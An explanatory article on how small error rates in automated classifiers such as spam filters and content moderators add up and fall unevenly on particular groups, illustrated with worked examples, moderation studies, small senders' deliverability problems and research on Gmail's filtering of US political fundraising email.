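# When Individually Minor Automated Errors Add Up to Systematic Harm

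## How small error rates add up and fall unevenly

Automated classifiers are programs that sort items into categories. Email providers use them to separate spam from wanted mail, social media companies use them to find posts that break their rules, and some teachers use them to guess whether a student or a chatbot wrote an essay. A single mistake usually does little harm, such as sending a newsletter to the wrong folder or removing a harmless post. But a large provider runs its classifiers on millions of items a day, and the mistakes may affect the same people again and again. It is hard to tell from an overall error rate whether this is happening, and to whom.

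### The basic measures

A spam filter typically gives each message a score, often an estimate of the probability that the message is spam, and filters out the message if its score is above a set threshold. In an example Google gives developers, a message scores 0.75, meaning a 75% likelihood of spam. It goes to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.7, but reaches the inbox if the threshold is 0.8.

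The filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate item that a system flags, blocks or removes. A false negative is a violating item, here a spam message, that it lets through. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives but let in more spam, and lowering it does the reverse, so whoever sets the threshold is choosing which kind of error to accept more of.

Several rates describe how often these things happen:

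- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the system wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that the system flagged correctly.
- Recall is the share of truly violating items that the system catches.
- The base rate is the share of all items that truly violate the rule, before any filtering.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions, flags and non-flags together, that are correct.

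The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that are wrongly flagged, while precision is the share of flagged items that are flagged correctly. A spam filter with a 1% false positive rate sends one legitimate message in a hundred to the spam folder. That rate alone doesn't determine how much of the folder is actually spam, which also depends on how much spam arrives.

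### When violations are rare

If a spam filter handles 1,000,000 legitimate messages a day and wrongly blocks 1% of them, it blocks 10,000 legitimate messages a day. The table shows how the filter's precision changes as incoming spam falls, assuming it catches 99% of spam.

| Spam messages a day | Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 990,000 | 10,000 | 99% | 99% |
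| 100,000 | 9.1% | 99,000 | 10,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9,900 | 10,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 10,000 | 9% | 99% |

The filter and its accuracy are the same in every row, but in the last row ten of every eleven flags are wrong. Accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. As Google points out, if only 1% of items are violations, a model that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

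The best-known version of this argument in computer security comes from Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network producing 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms well before the false positive rate got that high, so human review may not catch the errors.

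Recent moderation data show the same effect. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models on posts from the social network Bluesky. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, human annotators judged 2.7% unsafe, and the four main models' precision (the share of their flags that were correct) ranged from 31% to 55%. In another 1,000 posts, which Bluesky's own moderation service had already labelled, the annotators judged 83.7% unsafe, and precision was 87% to 88%.

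The models were far more likely to wrongly flag a safe post in the second set than in the random sample. Bluesky's service had already flagged the safe posts in the second set, so many of them were presumably borderline. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 3.5, the best model, wrongly flagged roughly two thirds of those posts, compared with between 1% and 2% of the safe posts in the random sample. Its precision was still higher on the second set because that set contained so few safe posts. The published figures also imply that the models were about 96% to 98% accurate on the random posts. A model that approved everything would have been 97.3% accurate, slightly better than the weakest of the four. These estimates are rough because they rest on about two dozen unsafe posts.

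Meta publishes both kinds of error rate for Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted that quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision at the end of June 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means that about 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were mistakes. The second rate is much higher because it is a share of removals rather than of everything posted, so it better describes the odds of a mistake for someone whose post has been removed.

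Measuring precision and measuring recall also take different samples. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky's service had labelled and agreed with the labels on 83.7% of them, which is the service's precision. That sample couldn't be used to measure how much the service had missed, so they also annotated 1,000 random posts. They found 4.5 times as many harmful posts in that sample as the service had, for a recall of 22.2%. An operator that reviews only flagged items can therefore measure its system's precision but not its recall.

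### What makes a deployment low-stakes

An operator can reasonably call a deployment low-stakes if no small number of wrong decisions would do serious harm, and if the operator has time to notice a pattern of mistakes and retrain the system before much damage builds up. Sorting email seems to meet both conditions, but deciding on bail fails the first because one wrong decision can keep someone in jail for months.

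European law makes a similar distinction. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the European Commission gives spam filters as an example of the minimal-risk class, for which the Act introduces no rules. Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers is in the high-risk class, and from December 2027 its providers will have to assess risks, keep logs and use training data good enough to limit discriminatory outcomes. The class depends on what a system is for, and the Commission's summary mentions how widely a system is used only for general-purpose models.

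Leaving minimal-risk systems alone can be defended, since rules cost money and misfiling a newsletter does less harm than denying a mortgage. The test for minimal risk, however, reflects the operator's perspective. A company that makes all the decisions can fairly judge them by their average, but each sender is affected only by the decisions about their own mail. The average also improves only if somebody notices the mistakes, and a sender whose message lands in a spam folder often hears nothing about it.

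### Volume and uneven rates

Errors add up most simply through volume. The filter in the example blocks 10,000 legitimate messages a day, or 3.65 million a year. If its engineers halve the false positive rate while traffic doubles, the same number of people lose a message.

Meta tracks this count separately. *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines it as the number of non-violating items that Meta's systems or reviewers remove, and notes that it rises with the amount of enforcement even if precision stays the same. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. For scale, 0.1% of 100 billion items is 100 million, although Meta gives 0.1% only as an upper limit.

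Meta calculates the count by measuring precision for each kind of violation and adding up the results. A single overall precision figure would mostly describe spam, because Meta acts on hundreds of millions of items of Facebook spam a quarter and fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement.

The same problem arises with groups of people. Suppose one group sends 95% of the legitimate mail in the example and another sends 5%, and the filter makes more mistakes with the smaller group, perhaps because its members write in a language that was rare in the training data.

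| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate messages a day | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.8% | 4.8% | 1% |
| Wrongly blocked a day | 7,600 | 2,400 | 10,000 |
| Average blocks per 50 messages | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The larger group has most of the errors, so an engineer who reads a random batch of complaints will mainly see messages from that group. The smaller group sends 5% of the messages but has 24% of the errors, at six times the larger group's rate. The overall rate is also a poor warning sign. If the smaller group's rate doubled to 9.6%, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.24%, which is easy to mistake for normal weekly variation.

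### Repetition for the same person

People send more than one message. If a filter wrongly blocks each legitimate message with probability *p*, a given message gets through with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, meaning that one block makes the next neither more nor less likely, then *n* messages all get through with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one wrongful block is what remains:

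1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A small gap in error rates per message becomes a large gap in how many people are affected. Over 50 messages, the chance of at least one error is about 33% for a sender in the larger group, where the rate is 0.8% per message, and about 91% for a sender in the smaller group, where it is 4.8%.

Long-term data on breast cancer screening can be used to check the formula. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed nearly 3 million examinations of 903,495 women. Doctors recalled women for a false alarm after 8.2% of annual digital mammograms. For ten rounds at that rate, the formula gives a 57.5% chance of at least one false alarm. The study's estimate, from a statistical model that allowed for women dropping out, was 56.3%. With screening every two years, or five rounds in the decade, the estimate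 fell to 38.1%.

The agreement is close, but only for the whole population. Among women in their forties who had annual screening with a newer three-dimensional technique, the ten-year figure was 31.0% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67.3% for those with extremely dense ones. (Radiologists read these scans, and a cancer scare is hardly low-stakes, so the study supports the arithmetic and says nothing about filters.)

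The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is its main weakness when applied to software. An email filter usually checks the same features each time, such as the sender's domain, the language and the newsletter's template. If it wrongly flags a newsletter on Monday because of those features, it will probably flag Tuesday's issue too.

The same error rate can do very different harm depending on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the smaller group consists of 1,000 senders with 50 messages each, which makes 50,000 messages and 2,400 wrongful blocks. If errors are independent, about 915 senders lose at least one message. Most lose only a few, and two or three lose eight or more. In the extreme case, 4.8% of the senders, or 48 people, lose every message they send and the rest lose none. The filter still blocks 2,400 messages, and the false positive rate is still 4.8%. A given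 sender's chance of losing anything falls from 91% to 4.8%, but the 48 people are effectively banned from using email. A sender affected by an independent error can try again, whereas their second attempt fails for the same reason as the first. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, and an auditor can't determine where from any error rate for the group.

In *Average Individual Fairness*, Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019) approach this problem through the theory of fair classification, beginning with a warning about group averages. In their example, a society is split evenly into men and women and, separately, into blue and green people. A classifier that jails all blue men and all green women, and nobody else, can have the same false positive rate for men as for women and for blue people as for green, even though it jails every innocent blue man.

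Their alternative is to give each person an error rate, averaged over the many decisions that classifiers make about that person. A system meets their standard if all but a small share of people, β, have error rates within a margin α of some common value. If each message counts as one decision, the independent version of the example passes, since every sender has the same long-run rate of 4.8%. Whether the concentrated version passes depends on β. It fails for any reasonable α when β is 1%, but passes even with α at zero when β is 5%, because the 48 excluded senders fit within the permitted exceptions. So the standard protects people like them only if the auditor sets β below the affected group's share of the population, which the auditor may not know beforehand.

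### Reuse by many organisations

A legitimate sender whom one provider blocks may still reach people through another whose filter makes different mistakes. Suppose three providers each wrongly reject 4.8% of legitimate senders. If their errors are independent, all three reject the same sender about once in 9,000. If they use the same filter with the same settings, all three reject the same 4.8%, or about one legitimate sender in 21.

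Sharing a filter does reduce the number of people who face any rejection. With independent errors, 13.7% of senders would be rejected at least once, compared with 4.8% under a shared filter, but everyone using the shared filter would reject that same 4.8%. Researchers call it outcome homogenisation when several decision-makers fail the same people more often than would happen by chance. They measure it by comparing the observed rate of total failure with the rate that independent errors would produce.

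Some of this can happen even when organisations use different software. Majumdar and colleagues compared two open models from different developers, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and found that they usually gave a post the same label. That agreement proves little on its own, since two good classifiers will agree whenever both are right, but it is worrying on posts that both get wrong.

### Disparity and error

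The worked example assumed that the blocked messages were legitimate, but in practice somebody has to establish that. Suppose an auditor knows only that a filter blocks 4.8% of all mail from one group and 0.8% from another. These rates are consistent with every blocked message being spam, in which case the filter made no false positives and the first group contains more spammers. They are also consistent with every blocked message being legitimate, in which case the filter treats the first group's honest senders far worse.

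A difference in how often a system flags two groups is a disparity, but it shows unequal error only if the system wrongly flags a larger share of one group's legitimate items than of the other's. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) makes this comparison precise with a criterion called equalized odds, which requires a classifier to flag groups at equal rates among items with the same true label. This means that the false positive rate, measured on legitimate items, and recall, measured on violating items, must each be equal across groups. Demographic parity, a simpler standard, compares flagging rates without regard to the items' true labels.

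In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which users assess one another's posts. Users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The researchers attribute this to a real difference in what the two sides share, because a flag in their data required agreement among users with diverse views, and because Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform. A critic can dispute whether such agreement is a good guide to the truth, but would then need evidence beyond the ratio itself that the flagged posts were accurate.

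A proven gap in false positive rates doesn't establish its cause. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that a group's higher rate may mean that it faces a lower threshold, which would indicate discrimination, or that it has a higher base rate of spam. In the second case, the operator applies the same threshold to everybody, but more of the group's legitimate messages score above it because they resemble the spam around them. This possibility is a good reason not to infer bad intent from the gap, but it doesn't help the honest senders in the smaller group, who lose six times as much of their mail under either explanation.

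## Spam filters and small senders

Many people who run small mailing lists believe they are in the position of the smaller group in the last section's hypothetical example. They send email for clubs, charities and one-person businesses, and they say it goes to spam more often than a large company's does. Their complaint is about deliverability, the ability of legitimate email to reach the inbox. The way filters work makes the complaint plausible, but few measurements test it directly.

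### How a provider handles a message

Suppose a choir emails its newsletter to 300 people. Large email providers keep the details of their filters secret, partly so that spammers can't work around them, but their published rules for senders describe the main stages of filtering.

One is authentication. The provider looks up records that the choir's domain (the part of its address after the @) should publish in the DNS, the internet's public directory of names. Three standards matter:

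- SPF lists the servers that may send mail for the domain.
- DKIM adds a signature to each message, which the provider checks against a key that the domain publishes.
- DMARC ties those checks to the address that the reader sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM passes for the same domain as the visible "From" address. The domain's owner can also ask providers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

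These checks identify who is responsible for a message but can't show that anybody wants it, since a spammer can buy a domain and authenticate mail from it.

The provider also considers the sender's reputation, its running estimate of how trustworthy a domain or IP address is. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* describe four ratings. Gmail rejects or filters out almost everything from senders rated "Bad", which have a history of regularly sending a lot of spam. It rarely marks mail as spam when the sender is rated "High", which means a history of very low spam rates. Yahoo's *FAQs* list further inputs, including the reputation of the links in a message and of the whole network that the sending address belongs to.

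Many mail systems also check blocklists, which are shared lists of domains or IP addresses linked to spam or abuse. Some of the evidence behind them comes from spamtraps, email addresses that exist only to catch senders who mail people without their consent. If nobody has ever used the address, any mail to it suggests that the sender bought or scraped a list. Other traps are abandoned addresses that have been reactivated, and these can catch an honest sender, such as a choir that hasn't cleaned its mailing list for ten years.

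Readers supply more evidence when they click "report spam". The filter also scores the message's content, such as its wording, links and formatting, and combines these signals. Yahoo usually doesn't send mail to the spam folder for poor reputation alone, but may do so if the message also has disguised links or comes from a badly configured server. A sender with a good reputation can therefore reach the inbox with messier content.

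The provider then delivers the message to the inbox or the spam folder, or refuses it. A refusal can be permanent or temporary, and after a temporary one the choir's server should try again later. Either kind normally returns an error code. The server gets no error code when the message goes to the spam folder, so the choir's records show a successful delivery.

### Why a short history counts against a sender

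All four of Google's ratings describe a sender's history, and small senders have little history to rate. A filter can therefore treat them worse without any rule about size. In a hypothetical case, the base rate of spam is 90% for mail from unfamiliar servers and 10% for mail from familiar ones, and wording like the choir's is three times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The newsletter would then have about a 4% chance of being spam if it came from a familiar server and a 75% chance if it came from an unfamiliar one. A filter with a threshold of 70% would deliver it in the first case and send it to the spam folder in the second.

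Occasional senders also find it harder to build a sending history. Google's *Email sender guidelines* advise people to start with a low volume, send at a consistent rate and avoid bursts, and note that daily senders can increase volume faster than weekly senders. A monthly newsletter conflicts with this advice because it sends a month's mail all at once.

Many small organisations pay an email service to send their messages, often from an IP address that they share with its other customers. Google warns that what any sender does on a shared address affects the reputation of all of them, so a small organisation can benefit or suffer from how the other customers behave. The senders also share a sending quota, and once they use it up, every domain on the address has to stop sending. A large retailer can pay for its own address and sends enough mail to maintain that address's reputation.

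### The rules since 2024

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began enforcing stricter rules for mail sent to their users, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. The main requirements are in Google's guidelines, Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* and Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*.

| | Gmail | Yahoo Mail | Outlook.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication for all senders | SPF or DKIM | SPF or DKIM | SPF, DKIM and DMARC recommended |
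| Who counts as a bulk sender | About 5,000 messages a day or more | "Significant volume", with no number | More than 5,000 messages a day |
| Authentication for bulk senders | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| One-click unsubscribe | Bulk marketing mail | Bulk marketing mail | Not in these rules |
| Complaint ceiling | 0.3% for all senders | 0.3% for all senders | Not in these rules |

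Enforcement has tightened in stages. Gmail began stepping up temporary and permanent rejections of non-compliant mail in November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Microsoft gave less than five weeks' notice of its rule, which it announced on 2 April 2025 in the blog post *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025). On 29 April, it changed what would happen to mail that failed. Outlook.com now sends such mail to the junk folder and may reject it if the sender doesn't fix the problem. Yahoo's ceiling was still 0.3% when Palisade, an email vendor, checked it in July 2026.

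Most small senders stay under the 5,000-message threshold and avoid the strictest requirements, but the threshold is easier to cross than it looks. Gmail adds up all the mail from a main domain and its subdomains, and it permanently treats any sender that crosses the threshold once as a bulk sender. A food bank that emails 5,000 Gmail users after a flood has to meet the full rules from then on, even if it never again sends more than 200 messages a day.

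Legitimate mail can also fail these checks. The forum post *Failed to send emails to outlook/hotmail recipients, returns error 550 5.7.515* (kho_dxc, 2026) describes a public service that emails 20,000 to 25,000 notifications a day. Outlook.com had begun to bounce many of them, apparently because their DKIM signatures failed. Microsoft seems to have applied its rule as written, and the recipients presumably wanted the notifications. The bounces would be false positives if the rule is meant to catch spam, but not if it is meant to catch unauthenticated mail.

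### What the complaint ceiling means for a short list

If one of the choir's 300 readers clicks "report spam", the choir's complaint rate is 0.33%, which is over the 0.3% ceiling. A mailing needs at least 334 messages for a single complaint to stay under that ceiling, and more than 1,000 to stay under the 0.1% that Google recommends.

Chance therefore matters much more for short lists than for long ones. The table assumes that every reader of every list has a 1 in 1,000 chance of complaining about a given message, independently of the others.

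| Messages in a mailing | Complaints needed to reach 0.3% | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 300 | 1 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.02% |

Readers dislike all four senders' mail equally, but a weekly newsletter to 300 people would reach the ceiling about 13 times a year, and one to 5,000 people about once in 85 years. The real figures for the choir would be worse, because each provider sees only its own users, and Gmail counts only messages that reach the inboxes of people it considers engaged. If 100 of the choir's readers are on Gmail, one complaint produces a rate of at least 1%.

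It isn't clear that Gmail or Yahoo would penalize the choir for this. Both state the ceiling for all senders, and neither publishes an exemption for low volumes. But the only specific penalty Google attaches to it is for bulk senders, who lose access to help with delivery problems until their rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Google describes the wider effect on delivery as gradual, and calculates compliance status from an average over several days. One complaint in 300 is weak evidence, so a sensible filter would give it little weight, but neither company has said publicly whether its filter does.

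Small senders have trouble finding out their own rate. Google's dashboards may leave out data on days when a domain sends little mail, to protect Gmail users' privacy. A 2024 version of Google's *Set up your Postmaster Tools account* put the volume needed for most dashboards at "up to the order of hundreds" of messages a day, while Microsoft has found that just over 100 a day to different Gmail users is enough for reputation data. Microsoft's own tool may also show no data below 100 messages a day, according to Suped, a vendor. A choir that sends email once a month will see mostly empty dashboards. Google's diagnostic tool can list sending too little email as one of a domain's problems.

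The published rate can also mislead larger senders, because a rate of zero can mean either that readers are happy or that they never saw the messages. Gmail counts complaints about mail in the inbox, so the rate falls when Gmail starts sending a domain's messages to the spam folder, where few people will report them. Google warns that a high rate may suddenly drop to zero for this reason.

### What researchers have measured

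A direct test would compare how often legitimate mail from small and large senders reaches the inbox. No public study appears to have done this, although several have examined parts of the problem.

Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues (2022), in *Not that Simple*, studied the technical side of email delivery. They asked volunteers to send one message to eleven addresses, each on a differently configured system, and used which copies arrived to infer what the sender's server supported. Between July 2020 and October 2021 they collected usable mail from 622 people at 436 providers. About 80% of the providers were small, handling mail for fewer than 150 domains. The researchers also opened accounts at 13 of the largest providers.

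One of the eleven addresses accepted only encrypted connections. All 13 large providers could deliver to it, but 44 of the 436 others, about 10%, could not, so a receiving system that required encryption would have lost mail only from smaller providers. Google added this requirement to its rules in December 2023. The share of small providers that fail it has probably fallen since the study. However, the volunteers may have been better equipped than most, because the researchers recruited them largely through network engineers' mailing lists and social media. In a sample of 417 domains from the study, 91% used SPF but only 54% used DMARC, so nearly half would have had to add DMARC before sending in bulk. The study didn't measure how often mail went to spam.

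Blocklists raise a different problem, because one IP address can have many users. In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) checked 151 public blocklists over 83 days for addresses that several people used. They found addresses shared at the same time by looking for two or more active users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent behind one address. They found addresses that passed from one customer to another by using the logs of measurement devices whose addresses changed about once a day.

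About 60% of the lists contained at least one address that several people were using at once, and about 53% contained at least one that changed hands daily. Each type made up only a little over 1% of the 2.2 million listed addresses. In the worst cases, 78 people shared a listed address and a listing lasted 44 days, but most of the shared addresses had only two detected users, and the addresses that changed hands stayed on a list for an average of three days. Because those addresses change hands daily, most of a three-day listing still falls on people who received the address after the offender.

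The counts are minimums because the method misses anyone who doesn't use BitTorrent. They cover people a listing could block, but the researchers didn't observe any actual blocking. In their survey of 65 network operators, 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly. For email, the risk is narrower than the figures suggest because most home users send mail through a provider's servers. The people most exposed are those who run a mail server on a home or office connection. Microsoft warns that it may refuse mail from dynamic IP addresses whether or not they are on a blocklist.

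Shared addresses are more common in poorer countries. North American and European organisations received most of the older IP addresses decades ago, so internet companies elsewhere often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, October 2025) describes how Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from hostile traffic, trained a classifier to recognise these addresses. On average, 7% of the requests from a shared address appeared to come from bots, compared with 13.1% for other addresses. Even so, Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from the shared addresses three times as often.

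A higher rate of abuse can't easily explain that gap, since the shared addresses had a lower rate on average. More likely, a limit suited to one person's traffic also catches many ordinary users sharing an address. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on shared addresses, and African addresses have the most users each. But Giotsas and Fayed give the threefold figure only for the whole world, and it concerns visits to websites, not email. A rule that treats an address as a person could harm email senders in these regions in the same way, though the figure doesn't measure whether it does.

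### Complaints from senders

In February 2026 Outlook.com began rejecting mail from many servers with an error message citing the reputation of their IP addresses. *Delayed email to Microsoft* (2026), a status notice from the email host MXroute, attributed the problem to a change in Microsoft's anti-spam system. MXroute's own delays lasted a little over two days. Spam Resource's *Seeing rate limiting deferrals at Microsoft OLC (Outlook Consumer/Hotmail) domains?* (2026) reported that Microsoft had added a note to its support form saying that "certain IP addresses" might be "temporarily rejected at higher rates". PYMNTS's *Microsoft Draws Internet Ire Over Wave of Email Blocking* cited a reader of the technology site The Register who had already noticed a spike in rejections in late January. Microsoft's own reputation tool showed no problem with the address of the reader's company, according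 to more of the reader's account on Slashdot.

Microsoft's note makes it likely that some of these refusals were mistakes. Most complaints about blocking don't come with evidence that strong. But nobody has published a breakdown of the senders who lost mail, so the incident doesn't show that small senders fared worse than large ones.

The best-known accounts come from people who run their own mail servers. In *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, the programmer Fenollosa (2022) explained why he had given up and moved to a large provider. He had set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, joined Google's and Microsoft's programmes for senders, and scored ten out of ten on a public test of his configuration. By his account, he had been the only user of his IP address for ten years and had never sent spam from it. Large providers still didn't deliver his mail. He blamed blocklists that cover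 whole ranges of addresses because of one offending address, and said that some providers delete messages without notifying anyone.

His account rules out the most common explanation, a badly configured server. But it is one man's account of decisions he couldn't see, and he didn't track how much of his mail failed. He suggested that large companies deliberately block small servers to stifle competition, then partly withdrew the claim in a footnote.

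The claim that spam filters treat charities and other small organisations worse rests on how the filters work and on testimony like Fenollosa's, because there are no public data comparing senders by size.

### The case for strict filters

Providers assume that most mail from unknown servers is abusive. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft give no figure for this in their sender rules, but even Fenollosa accepts that they need to filter heavily. Yahoo cites its duty to protect users from spam, viruses and malware. A looser filter would let more of these through to every recipient, including the small organisations that complain about filtering. A charity may lose more if its treasurer pays a fake invoice than it would from a year of misfiled newsletters.

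Still, some ways of stopping spam harm honest senders much less than others. Holzbauer and colleagues tested greylisting, in which the receiving server temporarily refuses a message and waits to see whether the sender tries again. It cut spam by 37%, and only 4 of the 436 mostly small providers failed to retry. Requiring encryption cut spam by more than 65% but would have blocked mail from about 10% of those providers. The spam figures come from a few expired domains that the researchers bought to attract spam, and spammers could adapt to either measure. But if a provider reported only how much spam it stopped, encryption would look clearly better.

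Fenollosa proposes that bans start at ten minutes and lengthen with each offence, and that blocklists stop covering whole ranges of addresses. He thinks these changes would place little burden on providers. Spammers would probably benefit from both, since they can rent a new address, often near the old one, whenever the old one is blocked.

He also wants legitimate senders to be able to appeal. Yahoo lets any sender request a review and may adjust the sender's reputation afterwards. Google's published process for escalating delivery problems is for bulk senders that meet all its rules. Neither company guarantees delivery of an approved sender's mail, although Google once ran a pilot programme for US political campaigns.

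His last suggestion is that providers send a daily notice to the administrator of any server whose mail they have deleted. The notices would make these errors easier to find, but they would also let spammers test which messages get through. Providers could reduce that risk by notifying only domains with an established record of good behaviour, but the choir probably wouldn't qualify.

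## Spam filters and US political fundraising email

Researchers have compared senders far more directly in US politics than among clubs and charities, because anyone can subscribe to both parties' mailing lists and count how many messages from each go to spam. Republicans have long complained that Gmail filters out more of their email than of the Democrats', and the counts support them. It is much harder to establish whether Gmail was wrong to filter that email.

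### The North Carolina State study

The best-known count is *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), by four computer scientists at North Carolina State University. They created 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and subscribed them to the mailing lists of 126 Democrats and 110 Republicans: Joe Biden, Donald Trump, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. From 1 July to 30 November 2020 they collected 318,108 emails.

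The researchers left 66 of the accounts untouched, 22 on each service, to see how the filters handle mail for a new user who never opens or moves a message. The table shows the averages for these accounts.

| Service | Democratic email sent to spam | Republican email sent to spam | Party filtered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 8.2% | 67.6% | Republicans, by 59 points |
| Outlook | 95.8% | 75.4% | Democrats, by 20 points |
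| Yahoo | Not given | Not given | Democrats, by 14 points |

Accounts on the same service had very similar results, and the age, gender and ethnicity that the researchers gave each account holder made no difference. As the election approached, Gmail marked a growing share of Republican email as spam, while the share for Democrats stayed below 15%. Gmail also marked a larger share of each party's email as spam in weeks when that party sent more.

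Gmail penalized Republican campaigns more than Democratic ones, while Outlook and Yahoo did the opposite with the same campaigns' email. This pattern is hard to explain simply. If Republican campaigns were just worse at sending email, Outlook and Yahoo should have penalized them too. But Outlook sent most of both parties' email to spam, so those two services aren't a neutral standard for judging Gmail.

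### What the 59-point gap means

Iqbal and colleagues wrote in their summary that Gmail marked "59.3% more emails" from Republicans as spam. Deseret News misreported this as Gmail being "nearly 60% more likely" to mark Republican email as spam, and others made the same mistake. The figure is a difference in percentage points. Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic emails as spam, so a Republican email was about 8.2 times as likely to go to spam.

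The party's own lawyers made a different mistake in the Republican National Committee's *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022), where they wrote that Gmail's spam rate was more than 820% higher for Republicans than for Democrats. The rate was about 8.2 times as high, which is about 720% higher. They also gave Outlook's gap as a relative difference (about 27%) and Yahoo's in percentage points (about 14) without noting the switch between measures.

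Even a correct ratio can mislead, because it depends on whether one counts the emails that go to spam or those that reach the inbox:

- On Gmail, Republican email was 8.2 times as likely to go to spam, and Democratic email was 2.8 times as likely to reach the inbox (91.8% against 32.4%).
- On Outlook, Democratic email was only 1.3 times as likely to go to spam, but Republican email was nearly six times as likely to reach the inbox (24.6% against 4.2%).

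Campaigns raise money from the emails that reach the inbox. The ratio between the two parties' emails that did so was more lopsided in Outlook than in Gmail, but Gmail matters more to campaigns because more Americans use it.

### Comparing similar emails

The parties may have written different kinds of email. The researchers couldn't have both parties send the same messages, so they used propensity score matching, a statistical method, to find pairs of similar emails among those they had collected.

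They began by training a model to estimate, from an email's features, the probability that it came from the party whose email the service filtered more. For Gmail, this propensity score is:

*e* = P(the email is Republican | its features)

They then paired each Republican email with a Democratic one that had nearly the same score, and discarded Republican emails that had no close match. They tightened the definition of "close" until the average scores of the two matched groups differed by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Two paired emails may still look different, but the features should balance out across the groups. For example, even if Republican emails used more capital letters overall, the matched groups should use about the same number.

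The researchers ran this matching seven times for each service. In one round, they matched emails on ten features of form, such as length, reading level, links, images and capital letters. In the other six, they matched emails on typical words from a group of topics, such as fundraising or policy issues. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every round. It shrank most in the rounds for campaign events, by about 17 points, and political issues, by about 16 points. Gmail had sent nearly all the Republican emails about Senator Lindsey Graham, South Carolina and the "radical left" to spam, and there were few Democratic emails on those topics to pair with them.

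This is good evidence that the emails' text and layout don't explain most of the gap. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers never matched emails on form and all the topics at once, so two emails matched on length could still differ in topic.

A bigger weakness is that the researchers matched emails but not senders. They decided against matching on the sender's server because more than 80% of each party's email came through four marketing companies, and they thought a filter was very unlikely to penalize such large companies' servers. But the parties had only two of their four companies in common. Republicans also used BlueHornet and Acoustic, while Democrats used Blue State Digital and NGP VAN. If one party's companies had better reputations or stricter rules for their clients, the effect would appear in the study as a difference between parties. The matching also didn't account for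 differences in sending domains, which Gmail rates too.

Some Republicans find this explanation plausible. In *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, Greenwood (2026) quoted Eric Wilson, who runs the Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation. Wilson credited the Democrats' fundraising advantage to their email marketing infrastructure and said it had nothing to do with their message or candidates.

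The evidence from Iqbal and colleagues supports the claim that Gmail's filtering depended on something that differed between the parties' campaigns and wasn't obvious from the text. This is weaker than their conclusion that a sender's political affiliation appears to play a role in filtering.

### When users sort their own email

The other 36 accounts tested whether users could change the filters' behaviour. On each service, four accounts read every email, four moved everything in the inbox to spam, and four moved everything in spam to the inbox. The last two groups repeated these moves every five days from mid-September.

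Reading the emails made almost no difference on any service, but moving them made a large difference on Gmail.

| What the Gmail accounts did | Democratic email sent to spam | Republican email sent to spam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59 points |
| Moved inbox email to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 30 points |
| Moved spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.34% | 5 points |

Outlook's filtering hardly changed when users moved email out of the spam folder. Its spam rates fell by about 5 percentage points for Democratic email and 8 for Republican email. Yahoo's filtering also changed little.

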